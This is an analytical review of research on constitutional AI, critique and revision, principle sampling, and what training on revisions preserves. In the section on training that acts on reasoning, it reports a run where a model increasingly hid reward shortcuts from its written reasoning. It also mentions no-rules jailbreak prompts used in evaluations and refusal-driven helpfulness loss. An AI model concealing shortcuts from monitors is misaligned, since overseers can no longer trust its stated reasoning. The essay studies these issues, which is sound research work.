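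Other evidence suggests that models can rely heavily on their written steps. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) had two small Qwen models follow chains of two to six invented facts, writing out each step. When they edited a step written by the 4-billion-parameter model, its final answer changed to the one implied by the edit 88.2 per cent of the time. They also left the text unchanged and replaced the model's internal activations at that step with those from a run in which the step was different. This replacement produced the answer implied by the different step 76.9 per cent of the time in the 4-billion-parameter model and 54.8 per cent of the time in the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

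Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing text overstates how far a model relies on its reasoning, because the model may just be rereading the altered words. But some of the 11-point gap may come from limits of the internal method, which reached only 83 per cent even when they used it on the underlying fact. Either way, their task encourages the model to depend on its reasoning, because each step supplies a name needed for the next, whereas a critique often contains only what the model could find again by rereading the draft.

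### Moral instructions and moral feedback

Research on moral self-correction, in which a model revises an answer to make it less biased or toxic, is closer in subject to constitutional AI. *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2024) studied the version without a critique, where the model receives only a general instruction, such as to avoid stereotypes. Its "superficial hypothesis" is that the instruction shifts the output towards a more acceptable answer without the model recognising what was wrong with the first one.

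Their evidence comes partly from the hidden states of Mistral 7B, the lists of numbers that the model computes at each layer. They trained a classifier to detect toxic text and used it to find a direction in the hidden states associated with toxicity. They measured how closely the states matched this direction, on a scale from 0 to 2 where lower is less toxic. From layer 23 onwards, the best value after self-correction was about 0.98 and the worst was about 1.03. They considered this difference too small to indicate a real change in what the model represents.

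Liu and colleagues also measured bias in separate components of the model. In multiple-choice questions about bias, repeated instructions reduced the measured bias in the attention heads, which connect words in the text, but increased it in the feed-forward layers, which many researchers regard as a store of knowledge. They took this to mean that the instruction gives the model a shortcut to a better answer and leaves the biased associations in place.

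The revisions seemed consistent with this. In a sample of 300 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, 87 per cent of the answers developed in a similar way over the rounds, with the model tending to keep the toxic phrase and add inoffensive text after it. In one example, a news item reports that a footballer called the opposing team "a bunch of cowards". The model kept the quotation and added that many people considered the remark toxic and insensitive.

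This example is poor evidence that the model failed to recognise the problem, since the added sentence is about exactly the right phrase. Keeping a quotation in a news report is also reasonable. The evidence from hidden states is weak too, because small differences in these states can matter. In the same paper, they predicted with 88 to 98 per cent accuracy whether one instruction would succeed where another had failed. And when Liu and colleagues put the correct answer into the instruction, the model answered every question correctly, but the measured bias did not disappear. The hidden states can therefore show some bias even when the model has all the information it needs.

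In *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) examined whether revision is also superficial when the model receives specific feedback. They tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Mistral 7B, and used a separate DeepSeek chat model to write the feedback. Mistral's average toxicity score was 0.053 without self-correction, 0.043 with a general instruction and 0.022 with feedback. Feedback also worked better than the general instruction on all eleven categories of social bias.

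Despite these gains, the researchers argue that the models cannot use feedback effectively. For each toxic prompt, they chose a much less toxic continuation and measured how similar Mistral's hidden states were to those for that continuation. The hidden states for the feedback alone were very similar, but removing the feedback from the model's input did not change the similarity. They also showed the model two of its own answers from the same chain of revisions and asked which was less toxic. It answered correctly less often than self-correction had reduced toxicity.

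Neither result shows that the feedback went unused. Both methods ran for five rounds, so extra attempts can't explain the fall in toxicity from 0.043 to 0.022. If the hidden-state measure registers no effect from feedback that halves the toxicity score, it is probably missing something. Choosing between two answers can also be hard, because the researchers picked them at random from a chain and they could be almost identical. The success rate instead compares the first answer in the chain with the last. The scores are still consistent with a weaker claim, that feedback reduces toxicity by reminding the model to be careful, without the model acting on its details. Giving the model feedback written for a different answer would have tested this, but the experiment did not include that.

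Feedback helped Mistral less when the model also wrote out its own reasoning, with toxicity at 0.029 instead of 0.022. When the two conflicted, the reasoning influenced the final answer more, even though the feedback was closer to the less toxic continuation. In constitutional AI, the model writes the critique itself, so it may give the critique more weight than outside feedback. This is an inference from small models, and the reasoning and feedback differed in more than who wrote them.

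Liu and colleagues (2025) attributed the success of moral instructions to reduced uncertainty in the model. This is compatible with the superficial hypothesis, since a model can become more confident in a better answer without identifying the fault in the old one.

### Training that acts on the reasoning

Training can also create a mismatch between a model's written reasoning and its behaviour. Google looked for this effect in a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning and was not part of any released model. Google was concerned about shortcuts, which are ways to score well without doing the task as intended.

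The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent, while mentions of shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61 per cent. The share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the signs in the solutions rose in proportion to the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant, which suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused the fall.

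This is a warning about written reasoning in general, because anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought that shortcuts were becoming rarer. But it doesn't test critiques, and the figures come from comparing the reasoning with the solutions, not from replacing the reasoning to see whether the solutions changed. The 2022 supervised stage also puts no such pressure on critiques, because they earn no reward and never enter the training data. The risk is more relevant to later methods that train models to write critiques before answering.

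### Swapping in a critique from another principle

None of these experiments replaces a constitutional critique, and no published study appears to have done so. A suitable experiment would start with a draft that, like the job advert, has two separate faults, and with two principles that each cover one fault. The model would write one critique under the principle about misogyny and another under the principle about illegal activity. Researchers would then ask for many revisions, always using the revision request about misogyny, but supplying the first critique for half and the second for the other half. Graders who don't know which critique the model received would check each revision for the sexist phrase and the cash wages.

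Let f(c) be the percentage of revisions that remove the cash wages when the model receives critique c. The effect of the swap is

f(tax critique) − f(sexism critique)

The two conditions differ only in the critique. The table gives invented results for three models.

| | Sexism critique: removes sexism | Sexism critique: removes cash wages | Tax critique: removes sexism | Tax critique: removes cash wages |
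|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model D | 95 | 20 | 60 | 90 |
| Model E | 95 | 20 | 94 | 22 |
| Model F | 97 | 95 | 96 | 96 |

Model D mostly follows the critique. Swapping the critique raises the rate at which it removes cash wages by 70 percentage points. The revision request also has some influence, since Model D removes the sexism 60 per cent of the time when only the request mentions it. Model E follows the revision request, and its critiques have little effect. Model F removes both faults whatever the critique is about. Testing models like F would require principles they don't satisfy by default, such as the one about sounding like a sensitive friend.

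The replacement critique has to be true of the draft, because a model that ignores a false critique may be responding correctly, as in the checklist experiments. Refusals also need to be counted separately, since a refusal removes both the fault identified in the original critique and the one identified in the replacement.

If the critique request about misogyny stays in the prompt, a critique about tax doesn't answer it, and the model may discount the critique for that reason. If the researchers swap the request as well, any effect could come from the request instead of the critique. A third version of the experiment could use a neutral request, such as "Identify a problem with this response", in both conditions. This would avoid the mismatch and keep the request constant.

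A further condition would show whether the critique helps by diagnosing the problem in the draft or only by reminding the model about sexism. The researchers would supply a critique written under the misogyny principle for a different draft, much as Banerjee and colleagues shuffled their feedback. They would then ask the model only to rewrite the response, so that the revision request didn't serve as a reminder too. If the model removed the sexist phrase as often with the borrowed critique as with the real one, the mention of sexism would be causing the removal, and the details of the diagnosis would add nothing.

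Telling a rate of 20 per cent from one of 90 per cent takes a handful of revisions per condition, while telling 20 from 30 per cent takes about 300. The experiment should also cover several model sizes, because the 2022 ablation found that critiques helped small models most. It should use many drafts, because a single advert could be unusual.

Even a large effect would support the transparency claim only for the changes the critique mentions. With the sexism critique, Model D also removes the cash wages in a fifth of its revisions, and someone reading that critique would not learn why.

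## Does it matter which principle is sampled?

A revision can follow its principle perfectly and still be a bad training example, because the principle may be unrelated to what is wrong with the draft. A student on an AI alignment course gave an example using Mistral 7B Instruct, in which a user asks how to steal an iPhone from an Apple store. The model condemns theft, then offers a hypothetical four-step plan: check the cameras for blind spots, create a distraction, hide the phone and get away.

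The student then applied the principle about misogyny, which calls for the strongest argument against the draft. The model wrote that it saw no direct evidence of misogyny, but that "distraction" might suggest using a woman to draw attention away. It called this interpretation far-fetched. The revision still explains how to steal the phone, including how to use a distraction. It drops the opening condemnation of theft but still discourages theft at the end.

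The model followed its instructions at both steps. The critique is relevant to its principle, and the revision contains no misogyny, as the revision request required, although the draft contained none either. But a new model trained on this example would learn to answer a question about theft with a plan for theft.

### The chance of drawing a suitable principle

The 2022 pipeline draws four principles for each prompt, so a later one can catch what an earlier one missed. Suppose that k of the sixteen principles cover a particular fault, and that all sixteen are equally likely. A single draw misses the fault with probability 1 − k/16. The draws are independent, so the chance that at least one of the four covers the fault is

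P(k) = 1 − (1 − k/16)⁴

The value of k depends on which principles count as covering the fault. For help with theft, a narrow count includes only the six of the sixteen principles that name illegality, so k is 6. A broader count adds every principle whose revision request is to remove harmful content in general, which brings k to 11. For some other faults k is only 1, such as those covered by the one principle that mentions children or the one about sounding like a sensitive friend.

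The table shows the chance that a suitable principle has come up by the first and fourth revisions, and the average over all four.

| Principles that cover the fault | By the first revision | By the fourth revision | Average over four revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 23% | 15% |
| 6 | 38% | 85% | 65% |
| 11 | 69% | 99% | 89% |

The last column matters if Bai and colleagues trained on all four revisions, as seems likely. On the narrow count, the model would have written about a third of the training answers about theft before drawing any principle that names illegality. On the generous count, it would have written about one in nine of them before drawing a suitable principle.

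Forbidding repeats would barely help over four revisions. The chance of drawing a principle that covers the fault would rise from 23 to 25 per cent if only one principle covers it (k = 1), and from 85 to 88 per cent if six do (k = 6). With repeats allowed, it would take 36 rounds to have a 90 per cent chance of drawing the only principle that covers a fault.

These figures count only opportunities to fix a fault. A model can draw a suitable principle and still miss the fault, and it can remove a fault that its principle doesn't mention. The second seems to have happened often in 2022. Bai and colleagues found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm, yet random sampling should give a principle that mentions neither harm in general nor crime on nearly a third of first draws. Some of those principles cover prejudice, which many of the red-team prompts invited, so they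 would sometimes have been suitable. Even so, the result is hard to explain unless the model often removed harm that its principle didn't mention. That would have made the training data safer, but it is evidence against the claim that each revision applies the principle drawn for it.

### Fitting the principle to the draft

The student tried to avoid bad matches by choosing principles to suit the draft. The first step was to reduce the sixteen principles to thirteen qualities, such as "illegal", "racist" and "age-inappropriate", and to note which principles mention which qualities. The model then listed up to three of these qualities that its draft showed. Each principle p received odds of being drawn according to a formula:

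odds(p) = |C| × log(13/|M|) × max log(16/nₐ)

Here M is the set of qualities the principle mentions, C is the subset of M that the model found in the draft, and nₐ is the number of principles that mention quality a. The maximum is over the qualities in C. The first factor favours principles that match more of the draft's faults, the second favours those with a narrow focus, and the third favours those that cover a rarely mentioned fault.

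For the iPhone draft, the model listed the faults "harmful", "unethical" and "illegal". One principle mentions harmful, unethical and socially biased content, so it matches two of them. By the student's count, eight principles mention harm and five mention unethical content, so the larger of the two logarithms is log(16/5). The principle's odds are 2 × log(13/3) × log(16/5), or about 3.4 with natural logarithms. A principle that mentions none of the listed faults has odds of zero, so the method would exclude the one about misogyny.

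The model answered "none" for about 60 per cent of drafts. The student trained one model without these drafts and another with them, drawing their principles at random. A third model used random principles for every draft. All three learned first from revisions and then from pairs of better and worse answers. GPT-4o scored their helpfulness on 80 questions, and the student judged by hand whether they avoided harmful answers to ten prompts. In the last column, each prompt came with a jailbreak, an instruction to act as an assistant with no rules.

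| How the student chose principles | Helpfulness (1–10) | Safe answers | Safe answers with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.01 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| To fit the draft, discarding drafts with no listed fault | 5.81 | 10/10 | 4/10 |
| To fit the draft, or at random if no fault was listed | 6.15 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| No constitutional training | 6.62 | 6/10 | 2/10 |

The poor result in the second row may have little to do with the principles, because discarding drafts left that model with about 1,200 harmlessness examples for the first stage instead of 3,000. The first and third rows make a fairer comparison. Those two models were equally safe, and the one with fitted principles was slightly more helpful, but its 0.14-point lead could easily be chance because each model was trained only once. Ten prompts are also too few to separate good models, since a model that passes all ten could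 still fail on up to about a quarter of similar prompts.

The method also relies on the model to identify faults in its own drafts. Some of the drafts with no listed fault were probably harmless, since this version of Mistral refuses some harmful requests. But where the model missed a fault, it could not choose a principle that fit the fault. A more direct test would be to revise the same drafts under random and fitted principles and compare the revisions before any training.

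In *SPRI*, Zhan, Azmat and colleagues (2025) had a model write new principles for each request. A second model scored these principles and gave feedback until they seemed useful enough. The first model then used the principles to write an answer, which it revised based on the second model's feedback.

One of their tasks was cognitive reappraisal, which means helping distressed people see their situation in a less painful way. The models replied to 30 Reddit posts, and GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 10 on how well they followed guidelines by professional psychologists. In one condition, the researchers gave the model a principle chosen at random from six that were unrelated to the task. One was about greeting clients from Saudi Arabia, and another was about sex education in American schools.

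| Model | No principle | Irrelevant principle | Principles written for the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.90 | 2.13 | 8.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.77 | 6.47 | 8.17 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.10 | 6.07 | 7.90 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7.53 | 2.80 | 8.03 |

An irrelevant principle worsened every model's score by more than a fitted principle improved it. The last column overstates the benefit of fitted principles, because the model saw one of the psychologists' guidelines as an example before writing its own. When it wrote them without seeing any examples, the four scores were 7.67, 7.77, 7.73 and 7.60, on average only 0.1 points better than with no principle.

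Repeated refinement seems to have made the irrelevant principles more damaging. GPT-4o mini scored 5.67 when it wrote its reply in one pass and 2.13 when it refined the reply over several passes. This is worrying for a pipeline with four rounds, but the comparison with constitutional AI is loose, because a principle about Saudi etiquette can change the subject of a reply to a grieving person, whereas the misogyny principle changed the iPhone answer little.

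The same six principles did not clearly hurt performance on more general questions. Zhan and colleagues trained models on answers written with these principles and tested the models on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model avoids common falsehoods. These models scored higher than models trained on answers written with no principle in eight of twelve comparisons. Models trained on answers with fitted principles scored higher still in all twelve, by 2.6 points on average, but those answers had also been through feedback and revision.

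### More principles, similar scores

Bai and colleagues varied the number of principles in the constitution, which might matter if the choice of principle does, and found no significant effect on the harmlessness of the revisions. They still saw an advantage in more principles, because more varied revisions would help the model explore different answers during reinforcement learning. Their evidence for that variety is unclear. In the caption of their graph they say they found more diverse revisions, but in the main text they only expect more diverse behaviour and say they did not study it quantitatively.

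The scores may be flat because any request to criticise and rewrite a harmful answer prompts the model to make it safer, almost regardless of the principle cited. Or the principles may overlap too much for the scores to show differences between them. Bai and colleagues describe many of the sixteen as quite similar, and nine of the revision requests include removing harmful content in general. A constitution with one such principle already covers most of what the preference model measures, so adding eight more would probably not raise the score. Adding the principle about a sensitive friend might change the revisions a lot, but mostly in ways that a harmlessness score doesn't measure.

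Testing a constitution that contained only the misogyny principle would help decide between these readings. If a principle's content hardly matters, revised answers about theft should be about as harmless as under any other constitution. If overlap explains the flat scores, many of the revised answers should still help the thief, as the iPhone revision does.

A fuller test would revise the same drafts under each of the sixteen principles and grade every revision against all sixteen. Let R(i, j) be the percentage of revisions written under principle i that satisfy principle j. If the content of the principles hardly matters, then for any given j, R(i, j) will be about the same for every i. If it matters, R(j, j) will usually be higher than the other R(i, j), because revisions written under principle j should satisfy it more often than revisions written under another principle. Revisions written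 under two overlapping principles would get similar scores on all sixteen. The 2022 experiment reported only one average score for each size of constitution.

*C3AI* (2025) compares a model fine-tuned on 58 principles with one fine-tuned on a selected 15. An LLM judge compared each model's answers with those of a baseline model, one principle at a time. The model trained on 58 principles won 45.5 per cent of comparisons and the model trained on 15 won 45.9 per cent. The similar results could mean that most of the 58 principles were redundant, or that neither constitution had much effect, since both models did slightly worse than the baseline overall. Win rates differed far more between principles than between the two models. Both models won about 55 per cent of comparisons on child-safe content and about 32 per cent on how an AI should represent itself.

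In the reinforcement learning stage, where a model compares pairs of answers, Bai and colleagues observed informally that drawing from all sixteen principles gave a noticeably more robust preference model than using the same principle for every comparison. However, choosing between answers is a different task from revising one. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) keeps the random draw for comparisons but suggests that averaging the judgements under every principle might produce better data. The researchers did not try this because it would have taken too much computing power. Revisions have no equally simple equivalent, since sixteen rewrites cannot be averaged.

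### Changing what the principles ask for

Constitutions whose effects are easy to recognise provide a clearer test. Hugging Face used one to train a sarcastic imitation of Grok. The team rewrote the revision request about insensitivity and another about crime, telling the model in the second to reject criminal plans "with a bit of humor". It left both critique requests unchanged.

The change of style is obvious in the published samples. Asked how to embezzle money, the model began "Whoa, there, partner!" and warned of fines and imprisonment. Asked whether morning or night is better for robbing a convenience store, it mocked the user's intelligence, then said night was better because fewer people would be around. It then suggested finding a legal way to make money. For the prompt "Hispanic Word of the Day", it told the user, "I bet you don't even know what it means to be Hispanic."

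All three revisions have the new tone, but only the first clearly achieves the tone's purpose. The second gives the criminal some advice, and the third is more insensitive than anything in the prompt. The team picked these samples partly because they were funny, so they don't show how often this happened.

Hugging Face also trained models on both sets of revisions and checked their answers to ten harmful prompts. After supervised training, the standard model gave ten safe answers and the humorous one gave nine. With a jailbreak, the standard model gave five and the humorous one seven. These counts don't reflect how differently the two models had learned to answer. This supports the second reading of the 2022 result, that a harmlessness count or score can stay flat while the principles change the answers considerably.

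Redgate, Bean and Mahdi (2024), in *Evaluating the role of 'Constitutions' for learning from AI feedback*, compared four constitutions for medical interviews. One copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet played a doctor and another played a patient. A third copy, the critic, read the conversation and gave the doctor up to 100 words of feedback, after which the doctor and patient started again. The critic had one of four sets of instructions:

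- *Best Practices*, a detailed guide to communicating with patients under six headings.
- *Empathetic*, a shorter guide to responding to feelings.
- *Doctor*, which said only that the critic was giving feedback to a doctor.
- *No Constitution*, which said only to give feedback.

The experiment has an advantage over the 2022 pipeline because only the critic saw the constitution. The doctor received only the critic's feedback, so any effect of the constitution had to come through that feedback.

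The researchers recruited 215 people to compare the final conversations on six questions, one for each heading in the detailed guide. Raters judged the *Best Practices* conversations better at building a relationship, involving the patient in decisions and responding to emotions. *Empathetic* helped only with emotions, as its contents would suggest. *Doctor* was indistinguishable from *No Constitution* on all six questions. So a constitution's content can make a difference through the critique alone, provided it gives the critic specific guidance.

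The detailed guide covers gathering and providing information, but raters saw no clear improvement in either. It also covers helping patients manage their treatment, but it did worse on this than *Doctor* or *No Constitution*. Redgate and colleagues suggest that managing an exchange of information requires planning and understanding what the patient knows, whereas a model can imitate sympathy by adding sensitive phrases. The 100-word limit on feedback may also have contributed, because the guide lists dozens of behaviours and a critic has to leave most of them out.

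The study is smaller than its number of raters suggests. It had two conversations per constitution, one for each fictional patient, so the raters compared eight conversations in all. Because the models' output is random, another run with the same constitution might have produced a better or worse doctor. More raters would make the judgements of these eight conversations more precise, but wouldn't show whether the differences would recur.

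### Showing every principle at once

In *Reflect*, Bell and colleagues give the model the whole constitution at every step instead of sampling principles from it, so no principle is left out by chance.

They tested the method on 500 prompts for each of their two constitutions, which have twelve and ten unfamiliar principles, such as mentioning major events in U.S. history. The table gives the percentage of the LLM judge's scores that counted as violations of a principle, before and after self-evaluation, critique and revision.

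| Model | Twelve principles: before | Twelve principles: after | Ten principles: before | Ten principles: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 47.3 | 13.3 | 16.9 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7.7 | 3.5 | 10.4 | 2.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.0 | 2.9 | 13.8 | 7.7 |

A general tendency to make answers safer cannot explain these falls, because mentioning the Great Depression doesn't make an answer safer. Models would also be unlikely to satisfy such principles by default. The principles' effects are visible in the published examples. For instance, after a critique called for gentle humour, GPT-4.1 mini compared an internet troll to a dinner guest who insists on juggling knives.

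Much of a constitution's effect may come from having its principles in the prompt for the first draft, though, before any critique. With no principles in its prompt, GPT-4.1 mini averaged 1.68 out of 5 for conformity to the twelve principles. With the principles in the prompt, its drafts averaged 4.55, and critique and revision raised this only to 4.65. The first average comes from a separate experiment, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is large. Similarly, in *RefineBench*, a checklist alone was nearly as useful for the first revision as a list of the faults. Critique and revision helped Claude Haiku 3.5 much more, raising its average from 2.90 to 4.16.

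A revision can improve an answer under one principle and make it worse under another, even when the prompt includes every principle. Claude's draft about taking lecture notes included a remark about shorthand in the Industrial Revolution, which Claude had counted towards the principle on U.S. history. After a critique about local resources, the revision added campus workshops and tutoring centres but dropped the historical remark and most of the instructions for taking notes.

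Showing the model the whole constitution also doesn't solve the problem of principles that don't fit the request. In the 2022 pipeline, an ill-suited principle affects an answer only when it is sampled. In Reflect, the principle about U.S. history applies to every request, including one about getting a child to do chores. Choosing principles that suit the request would still be useful.

In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell and colleagues later compared a model trained to reason over many principles at once with their own replication of constitutional AI. They report that the multi-principle model won 77 per cent of comparisons on principles that were new to it, and 59 per cent on financial principles, even when the constitutional AI model had the principles in its prompt. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sampling, because the multi-principle model had also learned to critique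 and revise its answers at the time of use, while the constitutional AI model answered directly.

### When the principle asks for harm

The most extreme change to a constitution is to reverse it. In *Reflect*, Bell and colleagues ran 500 red-team prompts with principles of honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness, then replaced "harmlessness" with "harmfulness". The average harmlessness score fell only from 4.95 to 4.68 out of 5. The researchers read the answers and found that the model had become more combative but had not complied with the truly harmful requests. It refused 12 per cent of them outright. (The averages for honesty and helpfulness were also exactly 4.68 under the reversed constitution, an odd coincidence that calls for some caution about the figures.)

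A model that stays harmless when its principle calls for harm is safer for ignoring that principle, but this also shows that a principle has limited power over behaviour that earlier training has strongly shaped. The model's harmlessness under an ordinary harmlessness principle is therefore weak evidence that it was following the principle.

The later experiments on Reflect-Reasoning suggest the same conclusion. On HarmBench, the untrained model complied with 7.5 per cent of harmful requests without a constitution and 3.1 per cent with a harmful one. Safety instructions produced a similar rate, 2.5 per cent, so two opposite constitutions had almost the same effect. The harmful constitution may have made the model more cautious by mentioning harm.

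Bias was easier to influence. Before Reflect-Reasoning training, Bell and colleagues gave the model questions about social groups that didn't contain enough information to single anyone out. Its bias score, where zero means no bias, was 0.302 under a constitution designed to induce bias and 0.04 under one designed to reduce it. The content of the constitution clearly mattered here, and the model's earlier training did not prevent it from following a bad principle. After Reflect-Reasoning training, the scores were close to zero under both constitutions.

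These newer models had all had some safety training, whereas the model Bai and colleagues used for the 2022 revisions was trained only to be helpful. It might therefore have followed a reversed principle much further than the newer models did, which would make it better for testing whether revisions depend on the principle at all.

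## How much of the principle survives training on the revisions?

The training examples leave out the principles and critiques, so the new model can learn about the constitution only from patterns in the revised answers. A requirement that most principles share, such as not helping with crimes, can survive this well, but one found in only a single principle may be almost entirely lost.

### What a model can learn from revised answers

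Supervised training makes each answer in the data more probable, given the request before it. With enough examples, the new model's answers to a request come to resemble the mix of revisions that the pipeline would produce for it. Let Pᵢ(y | x) be the probability that the pipeline turns prompt x into revision y when it draws principle i. If the sixteen principles are equally likely, the trained model π approaches their average:

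π(y | x) = [P₁(y | x) + P₂(y | x) + … + P₁₆(y | x)] / 16

The pipeline draws principles at random, whatever the request, so nothing in x tells the new model which principle lay behind an answer.

Suppose that revisions acknowledge the user's feelings 80 per cent of the time under the principle about a sensitive friend or therapist, and 10 per cent of the time under each of the other fifteen. The old model follows the principle well, since drawing it raises the rate by 70 percentage points. But the new model will acknowledge feelings in only about 14 per cent of its answers, 4 points more than if the principle had no effect. Now suppose that revisions refuse to help with a crime 95 per cent of the time under eleven broad principles and 80 per cent of the time under the other five. The new model will refuse about 90 per cent of the time. Real training only approximates these averages, but there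 is no obvious way for it to recover the differences between principles that averaging removes.

A revised answer can also fit several rules, so it doesn't show which one produced it. Suppose a user wants to forge a reference from a former landlord, and the revised answer declines to help and suggests offering a larger deposit. That answer fits a rule against illegality, a rule against deception and a rule against anything that mentions forgery. Only the third rule would block an answer to a user who asks how to spot a forged reference, and the training example doesn't determine which rule the model will follow. Including a reason in the revision, such as that the new landlord would be relying on a lie, narrows the possibilities.

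Many of the 2022 revisions give reasons, because Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that explains its objections instead of just refusing. In the wifi example, the point about privacy first appears in the critique, and the revision repeats it. A model trained on the revision can learn that objection without seeing the critique.

### The model trained in 2022

To test SL-CAI, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with pairs of models and choose the better answer at each turn. They converted about 18,000 of these comparisons, across 24 versions of their models, into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Only the gaps between Elo scores are meaningful.

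SL-CAI was less harmful than the helpful-only model that wrote its training data, but more harmful than a model trained by reinforcement learning on human comparisons of both helpfulness and harmlessness. It was less helpful than both models. It was more helpful and less harmful than the pretrained model it started from.

The helpful-only model needed prompting to produce a harmless answer. SL-CAI was less harmful than that model without any prompting, so training transferred some of the effect of revision to the first answer. But the crowdworkers judged harmlessness in general, so their choices don't show whether SL-CAI learned anything specific from the principles about children or sensitive friends. The averaging argument suggests that it learned little.

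SL-CAI's disadvantage against the model trained on human labels is harder to interpret, because that model had also undergone reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues meant the supervised stage mainly to shift the model's answers in the right direction and shorten the reinforcement learning stage that followed. After reinforcement learning, the constitutional model was significantly more harmless than SL-CAI and both models trained on human feedback. The finished model's harmlessness therefore does not measure what the revisions contributed.

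Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to favour answers that explain their objections. They suspect that this instruction lowered the harmlessness score of the model trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and raised that of the helpful-only model. SL-CAI's position between the two may therefore be different under other instructions.

With each revision, the preference model scores rose for harmlessness and fell for helpfulness, but these scores measure the revisions, not SL-CAI. A third preference model, trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, also scored each revision higher than the last. Bai and colleagues probably trained SL-CAI on all four revisions. If so, it learned from the first as often as from the fourth, and the fourth revision's harmlessness score overstates the harmlessness of the training data. Comparing the models they trained on one,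 two, three and four rounds of revision would show how much the later rounds affect the trained model.

SL-CAI's lower helpfulness is consistent with the falling helpfulness scores, but its training data also included ordinary helpful answers, which should have limited the loss on everyday requests. These answers made up about 27 per cent of the examples if the researchers used all four revisions, and about 60 per cent if they used only the last. SL-CAI also had no reinforcement learning for helpfulness, which could explain some of the gap.

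### What small models pick up

*Constitution or Collapse?*, the 2025 replication with Llama 3 8B, traces one example request through the pipeline. A user asks which bank robbers have been most effective at getting away with their crimes. The draft begins a list with John Dillinger. In its critique, the model finds nothing offensive but objects that the question hints at admiration for criminals. The revision discusses the severity of crime and acknowledges that some robbers succeeded in the short term.

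Zhang then trained the model on about 10,000 revised answers and asked it the same question twice. In one answer, the model said that robbery is a serious crime and that a robber's success is no reason to celebrate. This preserves the critique's objection, although the trained model had never seen the critique. In the other, the model apologized and said the question would take an immense amount of research. That answer is still reluctant, but it gives an excuse instead of the objection. GPT-4o, which chose the less harmful answer for the next stage of training, picked the second answer.

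This is one printed example, and the question may have been in the training data, because Zhang used the same collection of prompts in both stages. It still illustrates how a model can learn to withhold an answer without learning the reason to withhold it.

Zhang measured the results only after the second stage, which used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The fall in successful attacks from 71 to 42 per cent therefore reflects both stages. So does the fall in helpfulness on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations scored from 1 to 10:

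| | Before constitutional training | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| First turn | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| Second turn | 5.28 | 4.28 |
| Average | 6.05 | 5.46 |

Zhang suggests that the model lost helpfulness by declining toxic questions. But MT-Bench consists mostly of ordinary tasks such as writing and mathematics, and about four-fifths of the loss came in the second turn. Repetition in the model's output is another possible cause, since a follow-up is harder to answer well when the first answer ends in a loop.

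Zhang blamed the repetition on the emojis in the revisions, arguing that the small model had generalised from repeated emojis to repeated sentences. This is plausible, but Zhang had not yet tested it by training on clean revisions. One run with one small model is far too little evidence for the broader conclusion that self-improvement emerges only in larger models.

A later solo course project at Stanford, Zhang's *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, tried to fix this problem by having GPT-4o mini remove emojis, looping sentences, surplus sign-offs and broken endings from the revisions. The same model also cleaned the pairs of answers for the second stage, to keep any remaining repetition from re-entering the data there. Zhang instructed it to preserve the meaning of each answer without making it more or less compliant with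 the request.

The project doesn't yet show that cleaning works. It reports that training loss fell smoothly and that the model favoured the preferred answer in 68 per cent of pairs, up from 32 per cent. These figures show that the model was fitting its data, but they don't show that its own answers had stopped repeating. Zhang prepared tests of helpfulness, attack success and repetition but did not report results from them. Even a successful clean-up would not make the revisions follow the principle more closely, because the cleaner was not told to check whether they followed one and would accept an excuse about research if it contained no emojis.

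### Principles that show in every example

Unfamiliar principles make it easier to see what training preserves. For *Reflect*, Bell and colleagues fine-tuned a model on revisions written under their constitutions of such principles. Average conformity rose from 1.68 to 4.60 out of 5, about the level GPT-4.1 mini had reached with the constitution in its prompt and a round of critique and revision.

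A general habit of caution could not produce that result, so a constitution can survive training on revisions. The averaging argument may explain why it did better here than narrow principles would have been expected to do in 2022. Reflect applies the whole constitution to every revision, so a demand to mention U.S. history affects every training example instead of one in sixteen.

The score may exaggerate how much of the principle survived if Bell and colleagues are right that these models learned to name principles without following them, and that the LLM judge favoured such answers. For example, an answer about a child's chores could satisfy such a judge by mentioning "the historical spirit of the Great Depression", even if it contained no history. This mistake is easy to learn by imitation, because the names of the principles recur across examples, while how they apply differs each time.

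### Training the model to write the critique

In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (November 2026), Bell and colleagues instead kept the critique in the training data. Their model writes a draft, a decision to keep or revise it, and any critique and revision in a single output. Each training prompt comes with a new constitution, drawn at random from 125 principles, so the model has to read the principles in its prompt and cannot do well by learning one average set of values.

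Training has two phases. In the first, the model writes drafts and the larger GPT-4.1 supplies the evaluations, critiques and revisions, which the model learns to imitate. In the second, the model makes four attempts at each prompt, and reinforcement learning favours the attempts with the highest rewards. The reward is

R = 0.2 × (format + draft + revision + both + rank) + 0.1 × length

| Term | What it measures | Value |
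|---|---|---|
| Format | Whether the output has the required parts | 0 to 1 |
| Draft | Whether the draft beats, ties with or loses to the untrained model's answer | 1, 0 or −1 |
| Revision | Whether the revision beats, ties with or loses to the draft; 0 if the model keeps the draft | 1, 0 or −0.3 |
| Both | Whether the draft and the revision both win | 2 or 0 |
| Rank | The final answer's place among the four attempts | 1 to −1 |
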